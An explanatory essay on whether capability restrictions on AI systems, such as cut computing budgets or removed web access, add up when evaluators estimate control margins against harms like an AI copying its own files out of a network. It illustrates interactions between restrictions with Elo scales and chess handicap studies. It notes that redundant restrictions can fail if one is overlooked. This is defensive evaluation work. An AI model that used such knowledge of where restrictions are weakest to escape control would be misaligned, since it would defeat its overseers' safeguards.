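# Do restrictions on a capable AI system add up when estimating control margins?

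## What it means for restrictions on an AI system to add up

Developers can deliberately weaken an AI system by cutting the computation it spends on a task, taking away tools such as a web browser, shortening its memory or withholding information. Each of these limits is a restriction. Evaluators who worry that a system could do damage want to know how much safer the restrictions make it. They want to estimate the control margin, which is the gap between what the restricted system can do and what it would need to do to cause a specified harm, such as copying its own files out of a company's network.

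Suppose an evaluator has tested two restrictions separately and found that removing web access and reducing the computing budget each weaken the system's ability to carry out a harmful task. The company intends to impose both. The easiest way to estimate their combined effect is to add the two losses, because the number of set-ups needed to test every combination grows quickly as restrictions are added. For ten on-off restrictions, a full factorial experiment, which tests every combination of conditions, needs 1,024 set-ups, while testing the unrestricted system and then each restriction alone needs eleven.

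Restrictions are additive if the loss they cause together equals the sum of the losses each causes alone. Any difference between the two is the interaction. If the combined loss is smaller than the sum, the restrictions are subadditive, and an evaluator who adds the separate losses overestimates the control margin. If it is larger, the restrictions are superadditive, and the evaluator underestimates the margin. Whether a given pair is additive, subadditive or superadditive can depend on the units used to measure the losses, so the evaluator has to choose the units first.

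### Elo ratings and log-odds

The best-measured handicaps come from board games, and so does a convenient unit. Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo, place players on a scale of strength. The difference D between two ratings predicts how the higher-rated player will do:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here p is the chance of winning, with a draw counting as half a win. Solving for D gives

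D = 400 × log10( p / (1 − p) )

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of winning, and its logarithm is the log-odds. An Elo difference is therefore log-odds in other units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, and one unit of log-odds in natural logarithms is about 174 points. (Chess players also use "odds" for a handicap, as in "queen odds", where the stronger side starts without its queen. That is a different sense of the word.)

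Suppose a player scores 76% against some opponent. The odds are 0.76 / 0.24, or 3.17. The base-10 logarithm of 3.17 is 0.50, and 400 times that is 200 points. The official conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives 202. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to such tables. This is fair in the middle of the range but not at the extremes, where a score of 99% gives 798 points by the formula and 677 in the current table. For a perfect score, the formula gives an infinite difference, while FIDE treats the difference as indeterminate and enters 800 as a notional figure. Similarly, an evaluator whose restricted agent fails every trial has a rough lower bound on the loss but no estimate of its size.

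*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many justifications for using log-odds. The simplest goes back to a 1955 proposal by Good that odds should multiply along a chain of opponents. If Ann is a 2 to 1 favourite over Bob, and Bob is a 3 to 1 favourite over Carol, then Ann should be a 6 to 1 favourite over Carol. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which in Elo is 120 + 191 = 311 points.

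### A model with a term for each restriction

Paired-comparison models infer strengths from records of who beat whom. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every contestant i a strength u_i and sets

log-odds that i beats j = u_i − u_j

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Evaluators now also use it to rank language models, based on people's choices between two models' answers to the same prompt.

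The plain model leaves out the conditions of a contest. A covariate is a measured condition added to the equation as its own term. With home advantage, for example, the log-odds that the home team wins equal the difference in strength plus a constant for playing at home. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, simulated contests with such an advantage and then fitted the model without the term. The errors in the estimated strengths rose quickly as the advantage grew, and adding more contestants did not reduce them.

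A restriction can enter in the same way. Let A equal 1 when the first restriction is in force and 0 when it is not, and let B do the same for the second:

log-odds of success = u_i − u_j − aA − bB + cAB

The coefficient a is the loss from the first restriction alone, and b is the loss from the second alone. The product AB equals 1 only when both restrictions apply, so its coefficient c measures their interaction. The combined loss is a + b − c, so c is positive when the restrictions are subadditive. When the system faces a task instead of an opponent, u_j is the task's difficulty. The Rasch model of test scores, a close relative of Bradley-Terry, has this form. A similar regression on millions of human chess games can also estimate the loss from a missing piece.

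Interaction terms can be large. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, fits a model of this family (with a normal curve in place of the logistic one) to the choices of 303 Viennese students between pairs of European universities. A location in a Latin country lowered a university's appeal by 0.84 units. A good knowledge of Italian raised Milan's appeal by 1.00, more than cancelling the location effect.

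The additive version of the equation sets c to zero. It also makes three less obvious assumptions. The coefficient a has no subscript, so the restriction must reduce strength by the same amount for strong and weak systems, whatever the opponent. A single number must capture each contestant's strength, and the logistic curve must be the right link between strength and success.

All of these can fail. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, point out that a game can have a clear ranking and still not be additive across opponents. In an example of the type they construct, player 1 beats each of two rivals 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is favoured against both, yet Elo ranks player 2 first because player 2 wins more overall. Their alternative rating, which allows for more than one dimension, predicted results in real games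 better than Elo did. Some games also contain cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of Elo's transitivity assumption among Go programs and in human chess. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, let the data determine the shape of the curve and got better predictions in football, baseball and tennis.

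Elo is still useful, but a loss of 200 points against one opponent or on one task may not be equivalent to a loss of 200 points against a different opponent or on a different task. An evaluator who plans to add two losses should at least measure both with the same test.

### One table on two scales

Suppose the evaluator runs all four tests on a task that the system must not be able to do, and gets these hypothetical results.

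| Restrictions in force | Success rate | Odds of success | Elo relative to an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9 to 1 | +382 |
| A: smaller computing budget | 75% | 3 to 1 | +191 |
| B: no web access | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 25% | 1 to 3 | −191 |

Restriction A alone lowers the system's Elo rating by 191 points and B alone lowers it by 382, for a sum of 573. Both together also lower it by 573 points, to −191, so the interaction is zero. If the harm in question requires an even chance of success, the control margin is 191 points, and an evaluator who had run only the first three tests would have predicted it exactly.

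A alone lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points, and B alone lowers it by 40. If these effects added up, the two together would lower it by 55 points, to 35%. The actual rate under both is 25%, a drop of 65 points, so measured this way the restrictions are superadditive by 10 points.

The discrepancy arises because a success rate cannot rise above 100% or fall below 0%, so the curve that links strength to success is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Losing 191 Elo points moves the unrestricted system only from 90% to 75%, because it starts near the ceiling. Once web access has been removed, the same loss moves the system from 50% to 25%. For a weaker system that starts at 50%, the same two restrictions, with the same Elo losses, reduce the success rate to 25% under A alone and 10% under B alone. Adding those drops of 25 and 40 percentage points predicts a success rate of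 minus 15%, but the actual rate under both restrictions is just under 4%. In percentage points, the pair is therefore superadditive for the strong system and subadditive for the weak one, even though the Elo losses are the same for both.

Even for a single system, the two scales can disagree about whether the combined loss is more or less than the sum of the separate losses. If the last entry in the table were 30% instead of 25%, the combined loss would be 60 percentage points, still more than the sum of 55, but 529 Elo, less than the sum of 573. An evaluator could truthfully report the pair as superadditive in percentage points or subadditive in Elo, but readers would learn only from the second report that adding the losses in Elo overstates the margin.

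*The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a four-cell table in which three cells hold success rates of 60%, 30% and 80%. With no interaction, the fourth should be 50% if effects add in percentage points, 40% if they multiply success rates, 53.3% if they add in log-odds and 52.5% if the model uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. With a large enough sample, a result that counts as "no interaction" under one of these models is a significant interaction under another. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan) lists yes-or-no outcomes and scales with floors or ceilings among the cases where this problem can arise, and tests of AI agents usually have both features.

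No one scale is simply correct. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about observed rates from claims about what underlies them. In the memory experiment it describes, a longer delay lowers recall by 16 percentage points after thorough learning and by 30 after light learning, although the effects on an underlying "memory strength" are exactly additive. The difference in recall can be reported as it is, since a rate has only one scale, but it doesn't show that strength itself fell faster in one group, because nobody knows the curve that connects strength to recall. Harm depends on whether the AI system succeeds, so the evaluator's final answer has to be a success rate. But adding success rates can produce impossible numbers, as it did above. It is probably sensible to add the effects in log-odds and convert the total back to a success rate,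 though additivity in log-odds is a guess about the system that only a test of the combined restrictions can confirm.

### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Some interactions are real, even though changing the scale can create or abolish others. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revive the distinction between removable and nonremovable interactions that the psychologist Geoff Loftus drew in 1978. A removable interaction disappears under some rescaling that keeps all results in the same order. They illustrate how scale matters with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves about 14, so equal increases in speed save different amounts of time.

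For a 2 by 2 table without a reversal, such a rescaling always exists. In the invented table, A takes the system from 90% to 75% when web access is available and from 50% to 25% when it is not. Because these two ranges do not overlap, an evaluator can stretch the scale between 75% and 90%, or squeeze it between 25% and 50%, until they are equally long, without changing the rank of any result. "Additive on some scale" is therefore an empty claim for such a table. The claim becomes informative when the evaluator fixes the scale in advance, or when one rescaling has to fit many more cells.

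Rescaling that preserves order cannot remove a crossover interaction, in which a restriction weakens the system in one condition and strengthens it in another. If the last entry of the table is changed once more, to 55%, the smaller computing budget still hurts the system with web access, which falls from 90% to 75%, but helps the system without web access, which rises from 50% to 55%. Perhaps a system that cannot look anything up does worse the longer it guesses. Whatever the cause, no such rescaling can put 55 below 50. In the equation, a crossover occurs when c is larger than a or larger than b. Here c is 226 Elo points and a is 191.

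In a borderline case between the two, one restriction seems to have no effect once the other is in place. Wagenmakers and his co-authors advise caution here, because performance near the floor or the ceiling hides small differences. If the agent has no web access and already fails 98 times in 100, a smaller budget may seem to have no effect only because the agent's success rate has little room left to fall.

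Few reported interactions in psychology seem to survive rescaling. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined the 66 significant 2 by 2 interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classed four as nonremovable, meaning that they would survive it. The share seems higher in genetics. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined 188 significant interactions between genetic scores and sex in a large British health database. Taking logarithms of the measured trait eliminated 23% of them, and some power transformation eliminated 46%. The interaction for height vanished on the log scale, while those for testosterone largely persisted on every scale they tried. Since they tried only one family of transformations, the share that rescaling can eliminate is at least 46%. There is no reason to expect the same proportions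 for restrictions on AI systems, but a lone report that two restrictions "interact" is worth checking on another scale.

### Complements and substitutes

Scale alone can produce an interaction between two restrictions that have no special link. Often, though, the restrictions are linked by how the system uses the two resources they take away.

Two resources are complements when each is more useful with the other. Suppose the harmful task requires both a password and a network connection, and a system with both is rated 400 Elo points above a system with only one or neither. Taking away either one lowers the rating by 400 points, so the separate losses sum to 800. Taking away both lowers it by only 400, because the system already loses the ability with the first removal. Restrictions on complements are therefore subadditive, and an evaluator who adds the separate losses in this example overestimates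 the combined loss by a factor of two.

Epidemiologists know this kind of double counting well. *The causal pie model* borrows an illustration from Rothman, who devised the model. The lights in a house need bulbs, wiring, closed switches, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, the house goes dark, so each of the five is 100% responsible for the light, and together they are 500% responsible. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares of a disease that separate exposures account for can likewise sum to more than 100%.

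Two resources are substitutes if either will do. Suppose that the system can find a fact it needs by searching the web or by reading a stored copy of the same documents, and that a system with at least one of these stands 400 points above a system with neither. The system loses nothing if only one is removed, but loses 400 points if both are. Substitutes therefore make restrictions superadditive, so an evaluator who adds up the separate losses errs on the safe side. However, testing the restrictions one at a time makes each look worthless, so a developer might drop both. And once both are in force, a failure of either one restores nearly all of the lost capability. In this example, a single forgotten copy of the documents restores the full 400 points.

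These cases also show that the evaluator's starting point matters. An evaluator can count down, starting with the full system and removing one resource at a time, or count up, starting with the system under both restrictions and restoring one resource at a time.

| | Counting down: sum of the two separate losses | Counting up: sum of the two separate gains | Actual difference between both and neither |
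|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 800 | 0 | 400 |
| Substitutes | 0 | 800 | 400 |

For two resources, the errors from counting down and counting up are always equal and opposite, so the actual difference is the average of the two sums. The resources can be removed in either order, and the two losses in each order add up to the actual difference. Across both orders, the first steps are the two separate losses from the full system, and the second steps are the two separate gains from the restricted system, in reverse. The two sums together are therefore twice the actual difference. In the less extreme example from earlier, with a success rate of 30% under both restrictions, counting down gives 573 Elo points, counting up gives 485, and the actual difference is 529.

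Researchers who study the internals of language models have seen this asymmetry in experiments. In activation patching, they run a model once on a normal input and once on a corrupted one, then copy the internal signals of chosen components from one run into the other. This lets them break parts of the working run or restore parts of the broken one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the two procedures give different answers. If an output needs both components A and B, breaking either one has a visible effect, while restoring only one does nothing. If either A or B is enough, the pattern reverses. Both arrangements can occur in real models, the first when a later component depends on an earlier one, the second when a model contains redundant backups. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that a search which restores components one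 after another, and discards those that make no difference, can recover only one of two components that the output needs jointly.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this mismatch to classify connections as "both needed" if they show up only when researchers break something, and as "either will do" if they show up only when researchers restore something. An evaluator can classify restrictions similarly. If the losses from removing each resource alone from the unrestricted system are larger than the gains from restoring each alone to the fully restricted system, the two resources behave as complements on that scale, and adding up the losses will overstate the margin. This comparison requires testing the system under both restrictions at once, which the evaluator had hoped to avoid.

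## Estimating what missing chess pieces cost from millions of human games

Chess players lose pieces in almost every game, so an online chess server's records contain millions of games in which one side has less material than the other. In *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, Pav (2025) used such records to estimate the effect of each missing piece, in rating points. The estimates come from an additive paired-comparison regression with one covariate for each kind of piece.

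The games come from Lichess, a free chess server that publishes its records. Pav selected standard games from 2013 and 2014 that ended normally and in which both players had a rating of at least 1200, at least 50 recent games and at least five minutes on the clock. This gave 4,106,242 games. Pav then dropped very short and very long games and a few with unusual piece counts, took one random position from each remaining game, counted each side's pieces and recorded the final result.

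Pav then discarded every position in which the next move was a capture. When two players exchange knights, one of them is a knight ahead for a single move, until the other recaptures. Counting that as a real lead would make knights look less valuable than they are. The filter left 3,008,797 positions, and the regression on them gives

White's advantage in rating points = 14 + 0.94 × (White's rating − Black's rating) + 3T + 68ΔP + 195ΔN + 214ΔB + 311ΔR + 650ΔQ

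Each Δ is White's number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens minus Black's. T is 1 if it is White's turn and −1 if it is Black's, and the 14 is White's benefit from having moved first. The regression works in log-odds, which are converted here to rating points. If the players have equal ratings, it is White's turn and White is a knight down, the total is 14 + 3 − 195 = −178 points, so White's expected score is about 26%.

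A knight is worth 2.9 pawns, a bishop 3.2, a rook 4.6 and a queen 9.6. These values are close to the 3, 3, 5 and 9 that beginners learn. They are also close to the 3.05, 3.33, 5.63 and 9.5 that *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) derived from games that AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, played against itself.

The predicted effect of a double handicap is the sum of two coefficients. A player missing a knight and a rook should be 195 + 311 = 506 rating points worse off, which makes an equally rated opponent an 18 to 1 favourite and gives the handicapped player an expected score of about 5%. The regression cannot confirm this prediction because it has no product term for the two missing pieces. Its estimates would add up even if the real losses did not.

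### Correcting for noise in the ratings

The equation includes the players' ratings because stronger players both lose fewer pieces and win more often. Without the rating term, the estimated values of the pieces would include some of the effect of skill. But ratings measure skill with random error, which makes the estimated effect of the rating gap too small. The coefficient on the gap was 0.80 in the uncorrected regression, but it should be 1 if the gap is measured perfectly.

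Pav corrected for this with simulation extrapolation, a method that makes the problem worse on purpose. He added extra random noise to the ratings, reran the regression and watched the coefficient shrink, then repeated this with more noise. In the simplest theory the shrinkage follows

estimated coefficient = true coefficient / (1 + cσ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and c is a constant. One divided by the estimate therefore rises in a straight line with σ², and following the line back to σ = 0 gives the true coefficient. (Pav added a few higher-order terms because they fitted better.) He put the noise already present in a rating difference at about 58 points. In simulated games where he had set a knight's value to 45 points, the procedure recovered 45.09.

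On the real games, the correction raised the coefficient on the rating gap from 0.80 to 0.94 but barely changed the piece values. The knight's value fell from 197 to 195 and the queen's from 652 to 650. Errors in the ratings are therefore probably not the main threat to the accuracy of the piece values.

### What a piece costs at the start of a game

The figures so far are averages over positions from all stages of a game. Pav recommends much smaller values for handicapping games between unequal opponents. He took these from the earliest positions he analysed, plies 10 to 19 (a ply is one move by one player), and rounded them to the nearest 25 points. He made separate estimates for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting arrangements.

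| Missing piece | Standard chess, average | Standard chess, evening out | Chess960, average | Chess960, evening out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 68 | 25 | 71 | 50 |
| Knight | 195 | 100 | 222 | 175 |
| Bishop | 214 | 100 | 245 | 200 |
| Rook | 311 | 175 | 341 | 250 |
| Queen | 650 | 375 | 713 | 550 |

(The pawn figures are not quite comparable, because all the columns except the first come from regressions that value passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop, separately.)

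In standard chess, the evening-out values for the larger pieces are roughly half the averages. With these values, a missing knight and rook are equivalent to a rating deficit of 275 points instead of 506, which raises the handicapped player's expected score against an equally strong opponent from 5% to 17%. In Chess960, the same pair is equivalent to 425 points, and the expected score is 8%. Pav found that pieces matter more in Chess960, though he had expected them to matter less because luck in the starting arrangement plays a part. He suggests that players may rely less on memorised openings there, or that the gap may come from different estimates of the noise in the ratings.

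So three defensible readings of one study give 275, 425 and 506 points for the same two pieces, even before we consider whether the two losses add up.

### Where additivity strains

Pieces become more valuable as the game goes on. A rook is worth 174 points between plies 10 and 19 and 376 points between plies 60 and 69. Meanwhile, the coefficient on the rating gap falls from 1.04 to 0.71, and it reaches 0.54 by plies 90 to 99. A player rated 400 points above the opponent but down a rook is therefore ahead by 416 − 174 = 242 points in plies 10 to 19 and should score 80%. Fifty plies later, the same player is behind by 376 − 284 = 92 points and should score 37%.

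Pav attributes the decline to positions that nearly decide the game regardless of who is playing, which are more common late in the game. In an additive model, though, a lopsided position should not change the coefficient on the rating gap, since the two enter the log-odds as separate terms. The decline therefore suggests that material and skill interact. It doesn't prove this, because omitting an important variable from a logistic regression shrinks the other coefficients even when all the effects are additive, and this regression omits almost everything about a position except the piece counts. Pav thinks the model should have an interaction term for lopsided positions, but doesn't know how to construct it and expects that it would interfere with the noise correction.

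The value of a pawn also depends on how strong the players are. *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), a blog post, reports that for players rated around 2000, an advantage that a chess engine judges to be worth one pawn gives the same expected score, about 70%, as a 150-point rating lead. (This is more than Pav's 68 points, probably because an engine judges the whole position, while a bare count includes pawns that a player gave up for some other advantage.) A 150-point lead predicts 70% at every level, but a one-pawn advantage matters little to a beginner and a great deal to a world champion.

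One way to put this into a regression is to let a coefficient depend on skill. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, does so for the advantage of playing White, replacing the constant with

a₀ + a₁ × (average strength of the two players)

If a₁ is zero, the advantage is the same at all levels. The model could include a similar term for a missing rook. Such effects need measuring even when they sound plausible. For example, Glickman found at most a slight rise in White's advantage with rating in 11,802 decisive games between masters, although draws clearly became more common at higher ratings.

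Pav also lists terms for pairs of pieces as future work, such as the value of having both bishops or both rooks. Without them, losing a second rook must count exactly the same as losing the first. Some evidence suggests that large losses do not simply add up. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) removed single pieces from positions in grandmaster games and recorded how far the evaluation by Stockfish, a leading chess engine, fell. The typical fall was only 3.77 times as large for a rook as for a pawn, and only 5.14 times as large for a queen. They suspect that once a player is down a knight or a bishop, further losses change the expected result less and less.

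Human error also limits how much two handicaps can lower a player's score. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), a set of University at Buffalo seminar notes, shows how players' scores vary with an engine's evaluation in over 100,000 positions between opponents rated about 2000. Even in hopeless positions, scores level off at around 2.5%, which corresponds to a deficit of 636 rating points. Pav's average values for a missing rook and queen add up to 961 points, which would mean a score of 0.4%. Between players like these, the two handicaps would be subadditive, because opponents sometimes fail to convert winning positions. Stronger opponents fail less often, so the floor should be lower against them.

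### Confounding and interaction

A coefficient can mislead because of confounding or an interaction, which are easy to mistake for each other. Confounding occurs when something that influences whether a piece is missing also influences who wins. The estimate is then wrong even if the real effects are perfectly additive. An interaction occurs when the effect of a missing piece depends on other factors, so even an unbiased average is wrong for many individual cases.

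Skill is the obvious confounder, and the rating term controls for most of it. Deliberate sacrifices are harder to control for. In an analysis on the blog Publishable Stuff (2015), players who had lost a rook within the first ten moves were slightly more likely to win. Hardly anyone loses a rook that early, and the blog suggests that a couple of players who gave one up for a better position may have skewed the estimate. The result is not evidence that removing a rook before the game makes a player stronger. Logs of AI agents could be misleading in the same way. If agents search the web mainly when a task is hard, the runs without a search will succeed more often, and taking the search tool away will look harmless or even helpful.

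Unfinished exchanges, which Pav's filter is meant to remove, bias the estimate in a similar way. The filter raised the estimate for a knight from 147 points to 195 and for a queen from 479 to 650. The unfiltered estimates lie far outside the 95% confidence intervals around the filtered ones, which ran from 193 to 196 for the knight and from 645 to 653 for the queen. Pav concluded that the intervals were somewhat misleading and stopped reporting them. They cover only how much the estimates would vary with another sample of games chosen in the same way, which is very little with millions of games, and leave out the much larger uncertainty about which positions to include. A stricter filter, which also excluded captures on the move after next, changed the knight only to 199 and the queen to 656. That is mildly reassuring, though Pav still calls for a better way of picking out settled positions.

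Removing pieces at random in an experiment would eliminate the confounding but not the interactions. If a missing knight is a 100-point handicap between weak players and a 300-point handicap between strong ones, even a flawless experiment on an equal mixture of both might give an estimate of about 200, which is wrong for both groups. Only tests at different skill levels, or with several pieces missing at once, would reveal the interactions.

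The rise in piece values during a game may be part interaction and part estimation error. Pav believes that a lead in material matters more when few pieces remain, which would be an interaction. He also thinks late positions are less likely to fall in the middle of an exchange, which would mean the early values are too low.

### From equal humans to a much stronger player

In handicap games, a much stronger player usually starts without a piece against a weaker one. Pav's data contain little that resembles this. In 91% of the 4.1 million games, the players' ratings were within 300 points of each other, and the evening-out values use only positions from at least ten plies into the game. By then, a player who is a knight down may have an attack or a couple of pawns in return, while a player who starts without the knight has no such compensation. Removing a piece also changes the starting position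 in ways the piece count doesn't capture. Pav advises against removing pawns for this reason, since a missing pawn can free the pieces behind it.

How much a missing piece hurts the stronger player should depend on how well the opponent can use the advantage. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen was rated about 2840 in 2018. Taken literally, the evening-out value of 375 points for a queen means that he could have played without one and still scored evenly against a master rated 2465. That is hard to believe, given that *Sliding-Scale Problems* treats a single extra pawn as close to decisive between Carlsen and his challenger. Against a beginner, the value could instead be too high, because a beginner may not know what to do with an extra queen. Restrictions on an AI system may likewise weaken it less than expected if the people or systems guarding against it fail to exploit its weakness.

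Piece values estimated from human games may be especially inaccurate for engines. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) found that human players make larger errors as either side's advantage grows, while the errors of engines that are ahead hardly increase. An engine should therefore convert an extra piece into a win more reliably than a human, which would make the piece worth more to the engine.

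Pav's trial with engines is consistent with this, at least for the early part of the game. When he removed pieces from the starting position and had Stockfish play against itself, a missing knight was worth 250 points, compared with the 100 he recommends for human players. He says the difference could come from biased selection of the human positions, which would be confounding, and from Stockfish's greater skill at exploiting a lead, which would be an interaction. The comparison cannot separate the two because it changed both the players and the way the knight went missing.

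## Stockfish with shallower search and fewer pieces

A factorial experiment can measure two restrictions separately and together. Hintze (2022) ran one on Stockfish 11 in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*. He wanted a handicap system that would give a weak player a real chance against a strong one. Few records exist of people playing with pieces missing, so he had the engine play against itself.

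Hintze restricted Stockfish by limiting its search depth and by removing some of its pieces at the start. Search depth is how many moves ahead the engine looks, counting each side's move separately, and he tested every value from 1 to 20. He also tested 21 sets of missing pieces: none, each of the five kinds of piece alone (pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen), fourteen pairs, and one trio of queen, bishop and knight. Combining every depth with every set gave 420 versions of the engine. Each pair of versions played 18 games, nine with each colour, for about 1.6 million games in total. All games started from random Chess960 positions to reduce the effect of memorised openings.

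Depth is only a rough measure of computation. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the engine discards most possible moves early and follows a few well beyond the nominal depth. Going from depth 5 to 6 therefore doesn't add the same amount of computation as going from 15 to 16.

### From game results to ratings

Hintze first worked out how often each version beat, drew with or lost to each other version. He then ran a simulated tournament in which all 420 started with a rating of 1200. Ten million times, the computer picked two versions at random, drew a result according to how their 18 real games had gone, and updated both ratings by the usual rule:

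new rating = old rating + 2 × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

The first attempt gave ratings as high as 40,000 and as low as −5,000. Hintze attributes this to the many mismatches between excellent and very poor versions. If one version won all 18 of its games against another, it also wins every simulated game between them. No finite rating gap predicts a score of 100%, so the gap keeps growing as long as the two keep playing each other.

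He solved this by matching only versions whose current ratings were within 400 points of each other. The ratings then ranged from about 5000 down to about −2500. He repeated the tournament 50 times and averaged the results.

This range was still far too wide for real chess players, so Hintze converted the ratings to a more familiar scale. Stockfish has an option that makes it play at roughly a chosen rating. He matched the 20 versions that had all their pieces against eight of these settings, from 1400 to 2800, with 200 games per match. For each setting, he fitted an S-shaped curve to find the depth that would score 50% against it. This worked for depths between 2 and 12. A straight line fitted the resulting points well, and he extended it to the other depths.

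That gave each depth two ratings, one from the tournament and one from the line. Hintze fitted a seventh-degree polynomial to these 20 pairs and used it to convert the ratings of the 400 versions with missing pieces.

On the converted scale, the full-strength versions have ratings of 1614 at depth 1, 2464 at depth 10 and 3332 at depth 20. Cutting the depth from 20 to 10 lowers the rating by 868 points, and cutting it from 10 to 1 lowers it by another 850. Each level of depth adds about 90 points on average.

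The extended line reaches about 3400 at depth 20, and Hintze takes this as support for the line because it matches Stockfish 11's rating on a public list. But that list rates engines playing against a clock, not at a fixed depth, so the match may be partly luck. The line also assumes that each extra level of search depth adds the same number of rating points, whereas according to the engine-testing site rebel13.nl, it is well known that extra computing speed helps less as thinking time grows.

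### What a missing piece costs at different depths

Hintze's main finding is that the number of points the engine loses from a missing piece depends on how deeply it searches, so the two restrictions interact.

The same games could also show whether the losses from removing two pieces add up. Fifteen of the removals combine pieces that Hintze also removed singly, and he tested each at 20 depths, which allows 300 comparisons. However, he never compares the loss from a combined removal, such as queen and rook, with the sum of the separate losses. He plots the losses as curves and gives no table. The loss axis runs to 1,600 points for versions rated above 2500 and to 4,000 points for weaker ones.

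The closest thing to a result on combinations is that, in Hintze's ranking, losing a bishop and a pawn weakened Stockfish more than losing a rook. Hintze found this surprising because no common set of piece values predicts it. The two smaller losses could be superadditive, but it could equally be that a rook is worth less than usual at the start of a game, when it has little room to move. Pav's values for handicapping in Chess960 put the bishop and pawn together at 250 points, the same as the rook, so a small error could produce Hintze's order without any interaction between the two losses.

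Hintze's account of how the loss varies with strength is not entirely consistent. He writes that the weakest and strongest versions both lose more than average ones, but also that the effect of a missing piece shrinks as search depth increases. The losses could be largest for the weakest versions, smallest for average ones and somewhat larger again for the strongest, but then they would not keep shrinking with depth. Hintze suspects that the extra losses at both extremes come partly from how Elo ratings work, which he thinks inflates very high and very low numbers.

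The conversion is a bigger problem, at least for the weak versions. Hintze fitted the polynomial only to versions with all their pieces, the weakest of which is rated 1614. A depth-10 version can therefore lose 850 points and stay within the fitted range. A depth-5 version, rated 1982, can lose only 368, and a depth-1 version falls outside the range if it loses any. Ratings below 1614 are extrapolated from a seventh-degree polynomial, whose leading term grows 128-fold whenever its input doubles. Among versions rated below 2500, any loss of more than about 850 points depends on this extrapolation, and the axis runs to 4,000.

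The same problem would undermine a comparison between the loss from removing the queen and rook together and the sum of their separate losses. At a low depth, the combined loss would depend mainly on the shape of the extrapolated curve. Even within the fitted range, the polynomial stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, which can create or remove an interaction.

Draws may explain some of the pattern at the other end. Deep-searching versions drew more often than shallow ones, and against a wider range of opponents. Draws pull scores towards 50% and so shrink rating differences. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but corresponds to a rating lead of only about 60 points. Without the draws, the lead would be 391 points.

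Hintze offers this as a partial reason why missing pieces weaken deep searchers less, but it probably explains less than it seems to. His conversion values a level of search depth roughly the same at the top and bottom of the scale, so the converted loss is in effect the number of levels a piece is worth, multiplied by 90. Draws would lower the converted loss only if they hid the effect of a missing piece more than that of a missing level.

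The small number of games per pair matters less, because each version meets many opponents. In 18 games between equals without draws, the standard error of the score is 12 percentage points, or about 80 Elo. If the versions are spread evenly over the scale, each plays about 800 games against some 45 opponents within 400 points, which would reduce the standard error of its rating to around 15 points. Hintze is too optimistic in calling his measurement errors negligible, because his 50 repeated tournaments all draw on the same 18 games per pair. Repeating them averages out the randomness of the simulation but not the luck in the original results. Systematic errors can also build up across the scale, because versions play only opponents within 400 points and nearly twenty such steps separate the top from the bottom.

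The results in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* do not seem to have been replicated. Preprints.org, which hosts the paper, lists the April 2022 version as the latest. Hintze himself calls the results "a well-informed hypothesis and not the final answer".

### Evidence in the opposite direction

A set of informal matches with the same version of Stockfish suggests that a missing knight matters more when the engines think longer. In the forum thread *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, the grandmaster Kaufman (2020) discusses games in which Stockfish 11 started without a knight. The chess programmer Ed Schröder ran them at four time limits, each twice as long as the one before. Against Arasan 22, an engine rated 3141, Stockfish scored 50%, 46%, 43.5% and 37.5% as the time limit increased, a fall of 89 Elo points over an eightfold increase in thinking time for both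 sides. All eight of Stockfish's opponents improved their scores at the last doubling.

Each pairing played only 100 games, so the fall against Arasan could be partly chance, though similar results against other opponents make that less likely. A more serious weakness is that Schröder did not post matches between the same engines with all the pieces on the board. Stockfish's lead over Arasan in such matches may also shrink when both engines search longer, in which case the knight may not have become more valuable.

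Changing the starting positions had a much larger effect than changing the time limit. When Schröder switched to another set of knight-down positions, Arasan's score rose from 56.5% to 86.5% at the same time limit, a gain of 277 Elo. The older engine Fruit 2.1 rose from 13.5% to 69.5%, a gain of 466 Elo. The size of the handicap from a missing knight can therefore vary by hundreds of Elo depending on the starting position. Hintze's random starting positions average over this variation but don't remove it.

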